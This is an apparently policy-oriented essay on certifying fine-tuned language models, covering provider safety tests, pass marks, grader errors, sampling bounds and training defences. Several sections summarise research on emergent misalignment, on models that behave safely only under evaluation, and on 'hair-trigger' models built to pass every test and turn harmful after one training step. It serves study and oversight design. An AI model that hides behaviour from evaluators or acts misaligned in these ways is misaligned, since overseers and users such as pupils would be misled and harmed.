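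Even a good screen may miss data designed to defeat it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an experiment that Anthropic published in October, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that training data can pass a screen similar to the company's own and still produce a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. They describe such screening as one of several defences. A portal could use it to catch crude problems cheaply before anyone pays for training, but should base its decision on tests of the finished model.

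### Testing the finished model

After training, Microsoft's software simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and measures how often the answers are harmful, using the same four categories as the data screen. If the rate is too high in any category, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft does not charge for the training in that case either.

Microsoft introduced the procedure in May 2024 for two reasons, according to its blog post *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024). Customers worried that fine-tuning would accidentally remove a model's safeguards, and Microsoft wanted to stop people from adapting powerful models for harmful purposes. A test of the finished model can serve both aims because it does not depend on what the developer intended.

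The tests also cover models that a customer has only partly trained. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses a job receives a deployable copy of the model only after the safety evaluations are complete. If a portal tested only the final version, a customer could deploy an earlier, less safe one.

OpenAI's equivalent is more detailed. *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests a model after fine-tuning. They cover hate, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm, illegal acts, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, with some subjects split into two categories. Each category has its own pass mark. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and shows the developer which categories it failed.

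According to a job log that one customer posted in the forum thread on failed refusal tests, OpenAI's system took seven seconds to validate the files and about 47 minutes to train a version of GPT-4.1 mini. It began testing the model at once, but one test, apparently of whether the model still refused requests, hit an internal error. The system retried the test twice, and then the job failed. The customer got no usable model, although the log recorded no policy violation. Several others in the thread reported the same problem. A public portal would need a separate result for tests it could not complete, because a technical fault is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

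OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that these tests belong to. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with the original models on 14 January. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of GPT-4o but plans to retire deployed versions on 31 March 2027. A company can therefore lose a certified model when its supplier retires the base model, even if the certified model performed well in the tests.

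### General tests and tests for the intended use

Both companies check models with general safety tests, using mostly the same questions for every model regardless of how the customer will use it. This makes the checks easy to automate. If the results were public, a developer could also compare two models that passed the same tests.

General tests reveal little about whether a model is suitable for a particular job. The mathematics tutor could pass every category on OpenAI's list and still teach fractions wrongly or give away the answers. General tests may also be too strict for some uses. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death or injury, which a history tutor could hardly avoid. OpenAI tells developers to run their own evaluations to make sure a model suits their use, so the company that wants to sell the product also judges whether it is suitable.

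A certifier could take over this second task. For the tutor, it might ask teachers to write the kinds of questions pupils ask, including rude, off-topic and distressed ones. It would then check whether the app stays on the subject and responds sensibly if a child mentions self-harm. It would have to test the complete app, because the standing instructions and the filter affect the answers. It should also test the model without the filter, since filters can fail and the company might reuse the model in another product.

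Tlaie and Farrell argue that tests of the complete app cannot replace tests of the model, because some weaknesses appear only in rare or hostile conditions. A portal would probably have to offer both, with automated general tests for every model and more expensive tests written separately for each use, such as education or health care.

### Scoring the answers

A portal that handled thousands of models could not employ people to read every answer. Microsoft automates most of the testing in a separate tool for finished applications. A specially fine-tuned GPT-4o writes hostile prompts and sends them to the application, and another GPT-4o rates the risk in each answer as very low, low, medium or high.

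The certifier then has to turn these labels into a decision. It might count an answer as harmful if the label is medium or high, and calculate a failure rate for each category:

failure rate = harmful answers ÷ test questions in the category

Suppose a portal asks 100 questions in each of 13 categories, and the tutor gives 26 harmful answers, all about self-harm. Its overall failure rate is 26 out of 1,300, or 2%, which might look acceptable, but its failure rate in the self-harm category is 26%. Separate pass marks for each category, like those OpenAI uses, would catch this, while a single pass mark for the average might not.

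Mistakes by the grading model also affect the result. If it wrongly labels 2% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that gives only harmless answers will have a measured failure rate of about 2%, and will usually fail if the pass mark is 1%. The certifier would have to compare a sample of the labels with human judgements before choosing a pass mark. It might also use a grader from a different supplier, because a grader built on the same model as the one under test may miss the same problems.

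### Where to set the pass mark

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI gives figures for its pass marks in these documents. Microsoft refers only to an "acceptable rate". Keeping the figure private makes it harder for customers to tune a model until it only just passes, but a school then cannot tell how strict the pass mark is. A public certifier would find that secrecy hard to justify, and could publish the pass mark while keeping the test questions secret.

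The pass mark could be a fixed rate or a comparison with the original model. Suppose the limit is 3%, and the original model gives harmful answers to 2.9% of the questions and the tutor to 3.1%. A fixed limit would fail the tutor even though fine-tuning made almost no difference. A rule that a model must be no worse than its original, within some margin, would pass the tutor but also a model built on an unsafe foundation model. Using both rules would avoid this, since the fixed limit protects pupils and the comparison helps show who should fix the problem.

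Tlaie and Farrell recommend comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning, and class this as a test that requires some access to the model's internals. To compare only the answers, an evaluator just needs to be able to question both versions. But the result will still depend partly on chance if there are few questions, and neither rule will catch a model that behaves well only during tests. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a model may seem benign under evaluation and reveal dangerous abilities only under conditions known to the person who trained it.

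### After a pass, a failure or an appeal

On Microsoft's service, a model that passes becomes available for deployment, and a customer can choose to have it deployed automatically when training finishes. A public portal would issue a certificate naming the model, the test version, the date and the use the certifier examined. For a hosted model, the supplier would also have to confirm that nobody had changed it since.

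After a failure, Microsoft expects the customer to revise the training data or the intended use and submit the job again. Its messages list the categories of harm, so the tutoring company would learn, for example, that its model had failed on self-harm, but not which answers were at fault. More detail would help an honest developer repair the model, but it would also reveal the secret test questions. A certifier could instead provide similar examples that it does not use in the test.

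Developers also need to know that the same model will get the same result twice. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini had passed OpenAI's tests, but that a later version trained on the same dataset failed. The customer had kept all the settings the same, including the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, but didn't explain the cause. A single report cannot show how often this happens. The tests might have changed, or the two models might have differed slightly. Microsoft notes that training jobs with the same seed can in rare cases give different results. A certifier could tell these explanations apart by keeping the submitted model and each version of its tests, and rerunning the old tests.

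Neither company's documentation describes a formal appeal, and some customers turn to public forums. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one asked why OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe when the company's public moderation model had flagged none of the examples. A public body that can keep a product off the market would need a better procedure. A human reviewer could read the answers that the grader had marked as harmful, overturn mistakes, and allow exceptions with conditions. Ayala's organisation, for instance, might receive permission to train on violent material if its classifier could output only a label.

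### Duties on the upstream developer

The upstream developer, or the company hosting its model, could do some of this work instead of a certifier. Williams and colleagues suggest duties to monitor customers, vet them and limit what they may change. Companies already do versions of all three for models they host.

Microsoft continues monitoring after deployment, when a certifier would normally have finished its work. Its software looks for signs of repeated abuse, and Microsoft may then review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. An AI model usually does the reviewing, with additional checks by authorised employees. Approved customers can have the human review and the associated storage switched off, though automated review may continue. Monitoring of this kind might reveal, months after the portal had passed the model, that the tutor had begun answering dangerous questions in schools,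 but it would also mean that a supplier sometimes reads what children write.

Vetting restricts who may fine-tune a model. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 available only through gated access. In this method, the model learns from grades on its answers. A supplier can also limit which fine-tuning methods customers may use. Microsoft lists GPT-5 for reinforcement fine-tuning but not for ordinary training on examples of correct answers. Strict vetting can shut out harmless customers, such as a small tutoring company that might not get access to the newest models at all.

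Governments could make these duties compulsory and connect them to certification. A supplier that already blocks models for failing its own tests could also block uncertified models. The certifier would then not have to search for developers who had avoided the portal, at least among those who use hosted models.

None of this works once a developer has downloaded the weights and the supplier can no longer track them. The supplier could vet people before the download, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. Safeguards inside the model offer little protection either. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven developers. It found safety measures on the fine-tuning services for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but no tamper-resistant safeguards (ones designed to survive further training) in the weights released by DeepSeek,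 Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu.

Microsoft also hosts fine-tuning for some downloadable models, including Llama 3.3 70B. A host could test these as strictly as any other model, but a developer whose model failed could download the original and repeat the training elsewhere. For downloadable models, the law would therefore have to require the downstream developer to submit its model, or forbid customers such as schools from buying uncertified products. Testing would be easier than for a hosted model, because the developer could give the certifier the weights.

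## How fine-tuning changes a model's safety

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to dangerous requests, even if the training data has nothing to do with them. The size of the change varies widely between models and datasets, and sometimes fine-tuning makes a model safer. A certifier therefore cannot rely on the upstream developer's tests of the original model, which makes certification much more expensive. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the change, which makes it hard to set a pass mark.

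### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the experiments behind the policy brief by Henderson and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and a downloaded version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

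| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset.

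Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The test questions did not overlap with the training data, so the model had learned to follow harmful instructions in general, not just memorised ten bad answers. Qi and colleagues concluded that the safety training of the time, which used thousands or even millions of examples, had made only fairly superficial changes to the models.

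The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter more to a company like the mathematics tutor's. Both are collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, and nobody chose them to weaken a model's safety. Yet after one pass of training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to nearly a third of the harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may lose some of what it learned in safety training while it learns something else, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

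Fine-tuning consistently weakened safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other safeguards, which is another reason to give each category its own pass mark. Training more aggressively than the official guidelines recommend generally weakened safeguards more, even with the same data, so a certifier could not judge the risk from the dataset alone.

### Later tests on newer models

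Later research confirms that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, but not that it always does. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that earlier experiments used more or less arbitrary training settings, whereas a real developer tries several and keeps the version that does the job best. They fine-tuned four small open models, two from the Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics problems and science quizzes. After each of five passes through the data, they measured both accuracy and safety, testing safety with 1,840 questions from four existing collections.

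The models generally became less safe during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start, while the smallest model, with 1 billion, was less safe. The Qwen model with 4 billion weights started out quite unsafe, and fine-tuning often improved it. After training on mathematics problems, its most accurate version gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the safety questions, compared with 27% for the original.

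Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers. The last version was usually also the most accurate, so a company that trains its model thoroughly may end up with a safer one than a company that stops early. This is more reassuring than the 2023 results, but the experiments cover only small models and questions in English. Safety also depends on the training objective, which defines what counts as an improvement during training. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared six objectives on the same data, and their effects on safety diverged as the amount of training grew.

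A fine-tuned model can test as safer or less safe than the original, depending on the test questions. After training on mathematics problems, the Llama model with 8 billion weights was clearly safer than the original on one collection of questions, SORRY-Bench, and less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. A certifier that required a fine-tuned model to be at least as safe as the original could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on which collection it used.

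### Incoherent answers and unreliable judges

Some of the fine-tuning tasks required very short answers, such as a letter in a science quiz or "true" or "false". Models trained on these tasks often answered the safety questions in the same way. In one example from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a model asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder replied "FALSE". Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labelled the reply unsafe, although it gave no help with destroying evidence.

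Such mistakes can greatly distort a safety score. In the most accurate version of the smaller Qwen model, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% after training on the science quiz. For the larger model, it rose from 7% to 36%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues looked at the answers and concluded that Llama Guard was labeling answers that showed a lack of ability as unsafe, probably because its training data had included few exchanges of this kind.

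A certifier has to decide how to count incoherent answers. Suppose it asks a model 100 dangerous questions. The model refuses 37, gives harmful answers to 3 and replies to the other 60 with a single letter. If the judge labels half of the single-letter replies unsafe, the harmful rate is 33%. If the certifier discards the incoherent answers, the rate is 3 out of 40, or 7.5%. If it counts them as harmless, the rate is 3%. With a pass mark of 5%, the model would pass only under the last method, but that method would let a developer lower its model's harmful rate by making the model incoherent.

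A better approach would be to report incoherent answers separately and set a limit on them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to another language model, alongside safety. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task. That would help in testing a marking tool that returns only a grade, since its replies to ordinary safety questions would reveal very little.

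Judges also score fluent answers differently. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether the model did what the user asked. A model can answer a dangerous question with harmless general information, so the SORRY-Bench score was usually higher. For the smallest Llama model, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that small variations in training and testing, including in the randomness setting used to generate the answers, substantially changed the measured safety of fine-tuned models. A certificate would therefore have to state the test settings, and ideally the certifier would use the same settings as the deployed app.

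### Emergent misalignment

Most of these tests check whether a model helps a user who asks for something harmful. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They first reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published an extended version of the paper in January 2026.

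Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make some quick money. In 20% of its answers, the model did things like praise Nazi ideology, give dangerous advice or say that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the rate was about 50%.

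Betley and colleagues compared the model with three groups of controls. They trained one group on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but the users in the training data explicitly asked for it, for purposes such as teaching. None of the controls became broadly misaligned in the same way, so the researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself.

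The models trained on insecure code mostly continued to refuse openly harmful requests. A certifier that measured only refusals could have passed them.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports effects similar to those of insecure code after training on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, education and mathematics. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The researchers used thousands of deliberately wrong answers written by an AI model, which are very different from the tutoring company's transcripts of good lessons, even if those contain a few errors. Betley and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from at least partly synthetic data, and would like more tests on data written by people.

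Nobody has fully explained emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the subject it was trained on, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for training to reach. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict emergent misalignment, so a developer carrying out Hacker and Holweg's scan would probably miss it too.

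### The dispute over measuring it

Researchers usually have an AI judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and meets a minimum coherence score, which varies between studies. Many researchers use a minimum of 50, but *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) uses 30 and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 70.

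A model's measured misalignment rate depends partly on how its answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on odd but harmless data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and measured rates of 4.5% and 5.9%. A rate of about 5% may therefore mean only that the training data was unusual.

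Hao and Andrews (2026) argue in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* that the usual method overcounts misalignment. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on several ordinary datasets and read the answers that the judge had marked as misaligned. A model trained on fiction answered a question about diving safety with a long, rambling piece of comic writing. Another, trained on customer service conversations, told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket, which they attribute to ignorance. When they told the judge to count only signs of a generally misaligned character, the rates fell, and only traces of misalignment remained for the finance and fiction datasets.

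One of the original researchers replied that they had checked their judge by hand for GPT-4o. The researcher added that overcounting matters little for whether the effect exists but a great deal for comparing models. That seems right for research, but a certifier may still have good reason to fail a tutoring app over an answer that is not evidence of emergent misalignment. A pupil who believes the advice about the socket could be electrocuted whether the model was malicious or ignorant.

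Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to build a more reliable test. It has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. The researchers leave out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, and train control models on the same prompts with good answers for nearly all the datasets. For each behaviour, they calculate:

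change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A result of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The average change was largest for Ministral 3 14B (0.565) and smallest for Qwen3.8 27B (0.001), with Gemma 4 31B at 0.079, and had no clear relationship to model size. The controls stayed near zero, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in itself can explain the effect. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on general tests. The fine-tuning method reached only some components of Qwen's unusual design, which may explain why Qwen barely changed. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they could not measure variation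 between runs.

Individual behaviours changed much more than these averages did. Gemma 4 hardly changed overall, but its score for deception was 0.425. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions from the original experiments, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

### Defences during training

A supplier that hosts fine-tuning can change the training process to protect the model. In the 2023 experiments, adding 500 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, which was still far above the original 5.5%.

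*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on four datasets of harmful code or advice. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on bad security advice and then tested on general questions. Before this training, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned and 1.1% were incoherent.

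| Defence | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Effect on learning harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 19.4% | None |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's predictions | 2.0% | 1.8% | Could not learn arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| Adding an "evil" signal inside the model during training only | 1.8% | 5.3% | Severe harm to reinforcement learning |
| Telling the model to be evil during training only | 17.9% | 15.3% | Little |
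| Mixing in random harmless examples | 1.4% | 26.1% | Little |
| Mixing in specially selected harmless examples | 1.3% | 14.9% | Little |

In both "evil" defences, a signal or an instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour during training, so the weights need to change less to produce it. The developer removes the signal or instruction afterwards. The signal reduced misalignment by about 97% on average across the four datasets. But when a model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning with the signal added, its accuracy was 66% or 38%, depending on the signal's strength, compared with 91% without it. The instruction worked better in a larger model.

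Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected examples, which they chose because misaligned models were much less likely than an aligned model to give those answers. Adding 5% more data of this kind reduced misalignment by about 94% on average. However, the defence is meant to let customers teach a model whatever they want within their own subject, and a model trained on bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers to about half of the medical test questions. No certifier could accept that in a health app, though a supplier might.

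Mixing in good data may also hide misalignment instead of removing it. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code. Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards did not solve the problem either. Kaczér and colleagues' defence may work better, because they used different models and chose their harmless examples more carefully, but their general questions were also standard ones. A certifier should therefore include questions that resemble the developer's training data, which requires knowing what that data looks like.

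Other defences alter the model after training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning to keep them closer to those that the original safety training made. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems gave an accuracy of 68.5% and a harmful rate of 6.9%. The safest SafeLoRA version reduced the harmful rate to 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%. Another version had a harmful rate of 3.2% and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. To find that version, a company would have to try several and measure both safety and accuracy.

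But when the researchers trained the larger Qwen model on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate and more harmful than the ordinary one, with a harmful rate of 9.7% instead of 5.7%. A regulator that required every developer to use SafeLoRA would have made this model worse, and would not have found out without testing it.

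## What a passed test proves

A certificate records that a model gave acceptable answers to a particular set of prompts. A school that buys the mathematics tutor wants to know how often it will give pupils harmful answers. The test results can be used to estimate that rate if the deployed model has exactly the weights that the certifier tested and receives similar prompts. They are much weaker evidence if somebody updates the model afterwards, or has hidden a behaviour that the test prompts do not trigger.

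### Sampling error

Suppose a certifier gives the tutor 1,000 dangerous prompts, chosen independently and at random from a large pool, and gets no harmful answers. The tutor's true rate of harmful answers may be zero, but a model that answers one such prompt in 1,000 harmfully would also give no harmful answers in about 37% of such tests.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is an upper bound. The certifier looks for the highest harmful rate at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time. If the rate is p, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

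upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer.

| Prompts, with no harmful answers | 95% upper bound on the harmful rate | Harmful answers this allows in a million similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | About 1 |

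A model that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts could still give about 3,000 in a million queries. The true number may be far lower, but the certifier would need a much larger test to show it.

The bound also applies only to queries like those in the test, and most pupils will ask the tutor about fractions instead. If one query in a hundred resembled the test prompts, a million queries would include 10,000 of them, and the bound would allow about 30 harmful answers. The bound is also looser for a single category than for the whole test. If a portal tests a model with 100 questions in each of 13 categories and finds no harmful answers, the upper bound on the overall rate is about 0.23%, but the bound for self-harm alone is still 3%.

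A test can also provide less information than the number of prompts suggests. If a certifier writes 100 requests and phrases each one ten ways, the resulting 1,000 prompts are not independent. If the model always treats the ten versions alike, the test is only as informative as 100 prompts, and the bound is 3%. Grading mistakes can also raise the bound. If the grading model misses one harmful answer in five, a bound of 0.3% becomes about 0.37%.

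These figures assume prompts drawn at random from the certifier's pool, so they do not cover people who search for weaknesses. A pupil who wants to break the tutor will keep trying prompts until one works, then tell the rest of the class. A certifier can attack the model the same way before approving it. A failed attack is useful evidence, but the certifier cannot turn it into a percentage.

### Training the same model again

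A certifier tests one set of weights, but the model that customers use may come from a later training run. The tutoring company might retrain its model every term, for example, and a fine-tuning service applies the same procedure to each customer's data. Even if the data stay the same, each run produces a different model because parts of training are random, such as the order of the examples.

Choi, Kang and Ahn, in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how much difference this makes. They define a "recipe" as everything that determines the outcome of training except chance: the original model, the data, the procedure, the software and the rules for making random choices. They tested 36 recipes, combining nine models with four amounts of training data, and ran each one 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. Each run trained a model to recognise made-up answers to questions. A run failed if its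 balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and made-up answers, was below 70%. Guessing would give 50%.

Some recipes usually worked very well but occasionally failed badly. One had an average accuracy of 88%, with most runs at about 97%, but 12 of its 59 runs missed the 70% mark. Of the 27 recipes whose average cleared the mark, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. A customer who saw only the average, or one good run, would not have known how often the recipe failed.

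The researchers propose that developers make a failure-rate claim instead, which model cards, the documents that usually accompany published models, do not currently include. The claim has this form:

probability that a new run scores below the bar ≤ tolerance

The bar is the lowest acceptable score, and the tolerance is the highest acceptable share of failed runs. Somebody has to set both before the first run, because a developer who had already seen the scores could choose values that its recipe met.

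### How many runs are enough

To check a failure-rate claim, Choi and colleagues count the failed runs and calculate an exact binomial bound, also known as a Clopper–Pearson bound. This extends the reasoning about 1,000 prompts to cases in which some attempts fail. If k of N runs failed, the bound is the failure probability b that solves:

Σ C(N, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)^(N − j) = error level, summed from j = 0 to k

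C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. The left side is the chance of k or fewer failures if the true failure probability is b. The error level is the largest acceptable chance of approving a recipe that fails more often than the tolerance allows. The claim holds if the bound is no higher than the tolerance.

If no run fails, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᴺ = error level. Solving for N gives the minimum number of runs, because a recipe cannot do better than zero failures. The researchers calculate this minimum for three settings, each with the tolerance equal to the error level.

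| Tolerance and error level | Minimum number of runs | Chance that a recipe failing exactly as often as the tolerance has no failures in that many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.90²² = 9.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% |
| 1% | 459 | 0.99⁴⁵⁹ = 0.99% |

With 21 runs at the 10% setting, the chance would be 10.9%, which is just too high.

Two recipes show how the bound works at the 10% setting. One, based on a small model called BERT-base, had no failures in 59 runs. Its bound is 3.8%, which supports the claim that its failure rate is below 10%. Another, based on DeBERTa-v3-base, had 3 failures in 59 runs. Its observed failure rate is only 5%, but its bound is 11.0%, so the test does not support the same claim. A recipe that failed one time in ten would have three or fewer failures in about 15% of such experiments, which is above the allowed error level. The DeBERTa recipe would have passed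 with two failures.

This caution means that acceptable recipes can fail the test. A recipe that fails in 5% of runs is within a 10% tolerance, but it has only a 43% chance of passing with 59 runs. The developer would need 128 runs to give it an 80% chance. The researchers therefore call an unsuccessful claim "not established", which does not mean that the recipe is bad.

Passing on one dataset does not show that a fine-tuning procedure will pass on another. The BERT-base procedure had no failures in 59 runs on questions and answers, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs on spotting made-up statements in dialogue and in 5 of 29 on spotting them in summaries. The researchers adapted four models to each of these two tasks, and none of the eight new procedures met the 10% tolerance. A supplier therefore could not certify its procedure once and expect the result to hold for every customer.

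These experiments measured how well models did a task, not whether they refused harmful requests. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* warns against reading an established claim as a safety certificate. Refusals might vary more or less between runs than accuracy does. Fraser and colleagues found that small variations in training change measured safety, so this seems worth testing. A certifier could use the same method with a different threshold, such as a harmful response rate of at most 3%.

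One customer's training run on OpenAI's service took 47 minutes. At that rate, 22 runs would take the tutoring company about 17 hours of training, before any testing. Repeated runs are useful if the company or its supplier retrains automatically and cannot test every new version thoroughly. They aren't needed to certify one model whose weights never change, because the certifier can test that model directly.

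An ordinary pass is also weaker evidence of safety when a developer can make repeated attempts. A model that responds harmfully to 0.3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses in a 1,000-prompt test. If a company submits ten such models and the certifier uses new prompts each time, the chance that at least one gets this clean result is about 40%. Choi and colleagues deal with the same problem by dividing the allowed probability of error among all the developer's planned attempts. A certifier could do this too, and record earlier failures on the certificate.

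### Hair-trigger alignment

In these experiments, runs failed by chance. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that someone could prepare to pass every test and then misbehave after an update.

They start with a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input and an output. One pair might be a request for help with building a bomb and an answer that explains how. A model is statically aligned if it never gives a forbidden output to any of these inputs. It is robustly aligned for a particular set of training data if this is still true after one training step on that data, whatever the size of the step:

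new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient depends on the current weights as well as the training data. Real fine-tuning usually takes many steps, so passing a one-step test is a minimal requirement.

Bakman and colleagues prove that static alignment does not guarantee robust alignment, whatever the forbidden pairs are and however harmless the training data. They also prove that no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions, and that there is no general limit on how much misbehaviour a model can hide in this way. The number of forbidden answers that one training step can release grows in proportion to the size of the hidden layer. According to their short summary, a layer with h units can hide up to h − 1 forbidden answers.

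The proof relies on the fact that two models can give identical answers and still learn differently. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by two weights, one after the other. Its output equals its input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no one could tell the two versions apart by comparing their answers.

Suppose both models are now trained for one step on the same example. The input is 1, the correct output is 0, the step size is 0.01, and the loss is half the squared error. Because the input is 1, the gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the other weight. In the first model, both weights fall from 1 to 0.99, and the output falls to about 0.98. In the model with weights of 10 and 0.1, the larger weight hardly changes, but the smaller one falls by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to zero, so the output also becomes 0.

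In the full proof, the model's weights are matrices, or tables of numbers. Bakman and colleagues multiply one weight matrix by a matrix A and the next by the inverse of A, so the two changes cancel out and every answer stays the same. They then show that someone can choose A so that one training step makes the model give a particular forbidden answer.

### The assumptions and the experiments

The proof covers a simplified case. It replaces the model with a basic neural network that closely approximates it, and updates only the last two layers. The network outputs a single number, and training minimises the squared error, although the researchers say the argument extends to other measures of error. The proof also requires some technical conditions, such as that the model does not already fit the update data perfectly. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training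 produces them.

To test whether the problem can occur in real language models, Bakman and colleagues deliberately built fragile versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to behave well with its current weights but badly after one simulated training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions that Qi and colleagues also used. They then took one real step on various kinds of harmless data and gave the models harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 rated as safe.

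| Data used for the update | Llama, original | Llama, fragile | Mistral, original | Mistral, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

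Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original. A certifier that compared the two would have preferred the sabotaged one.

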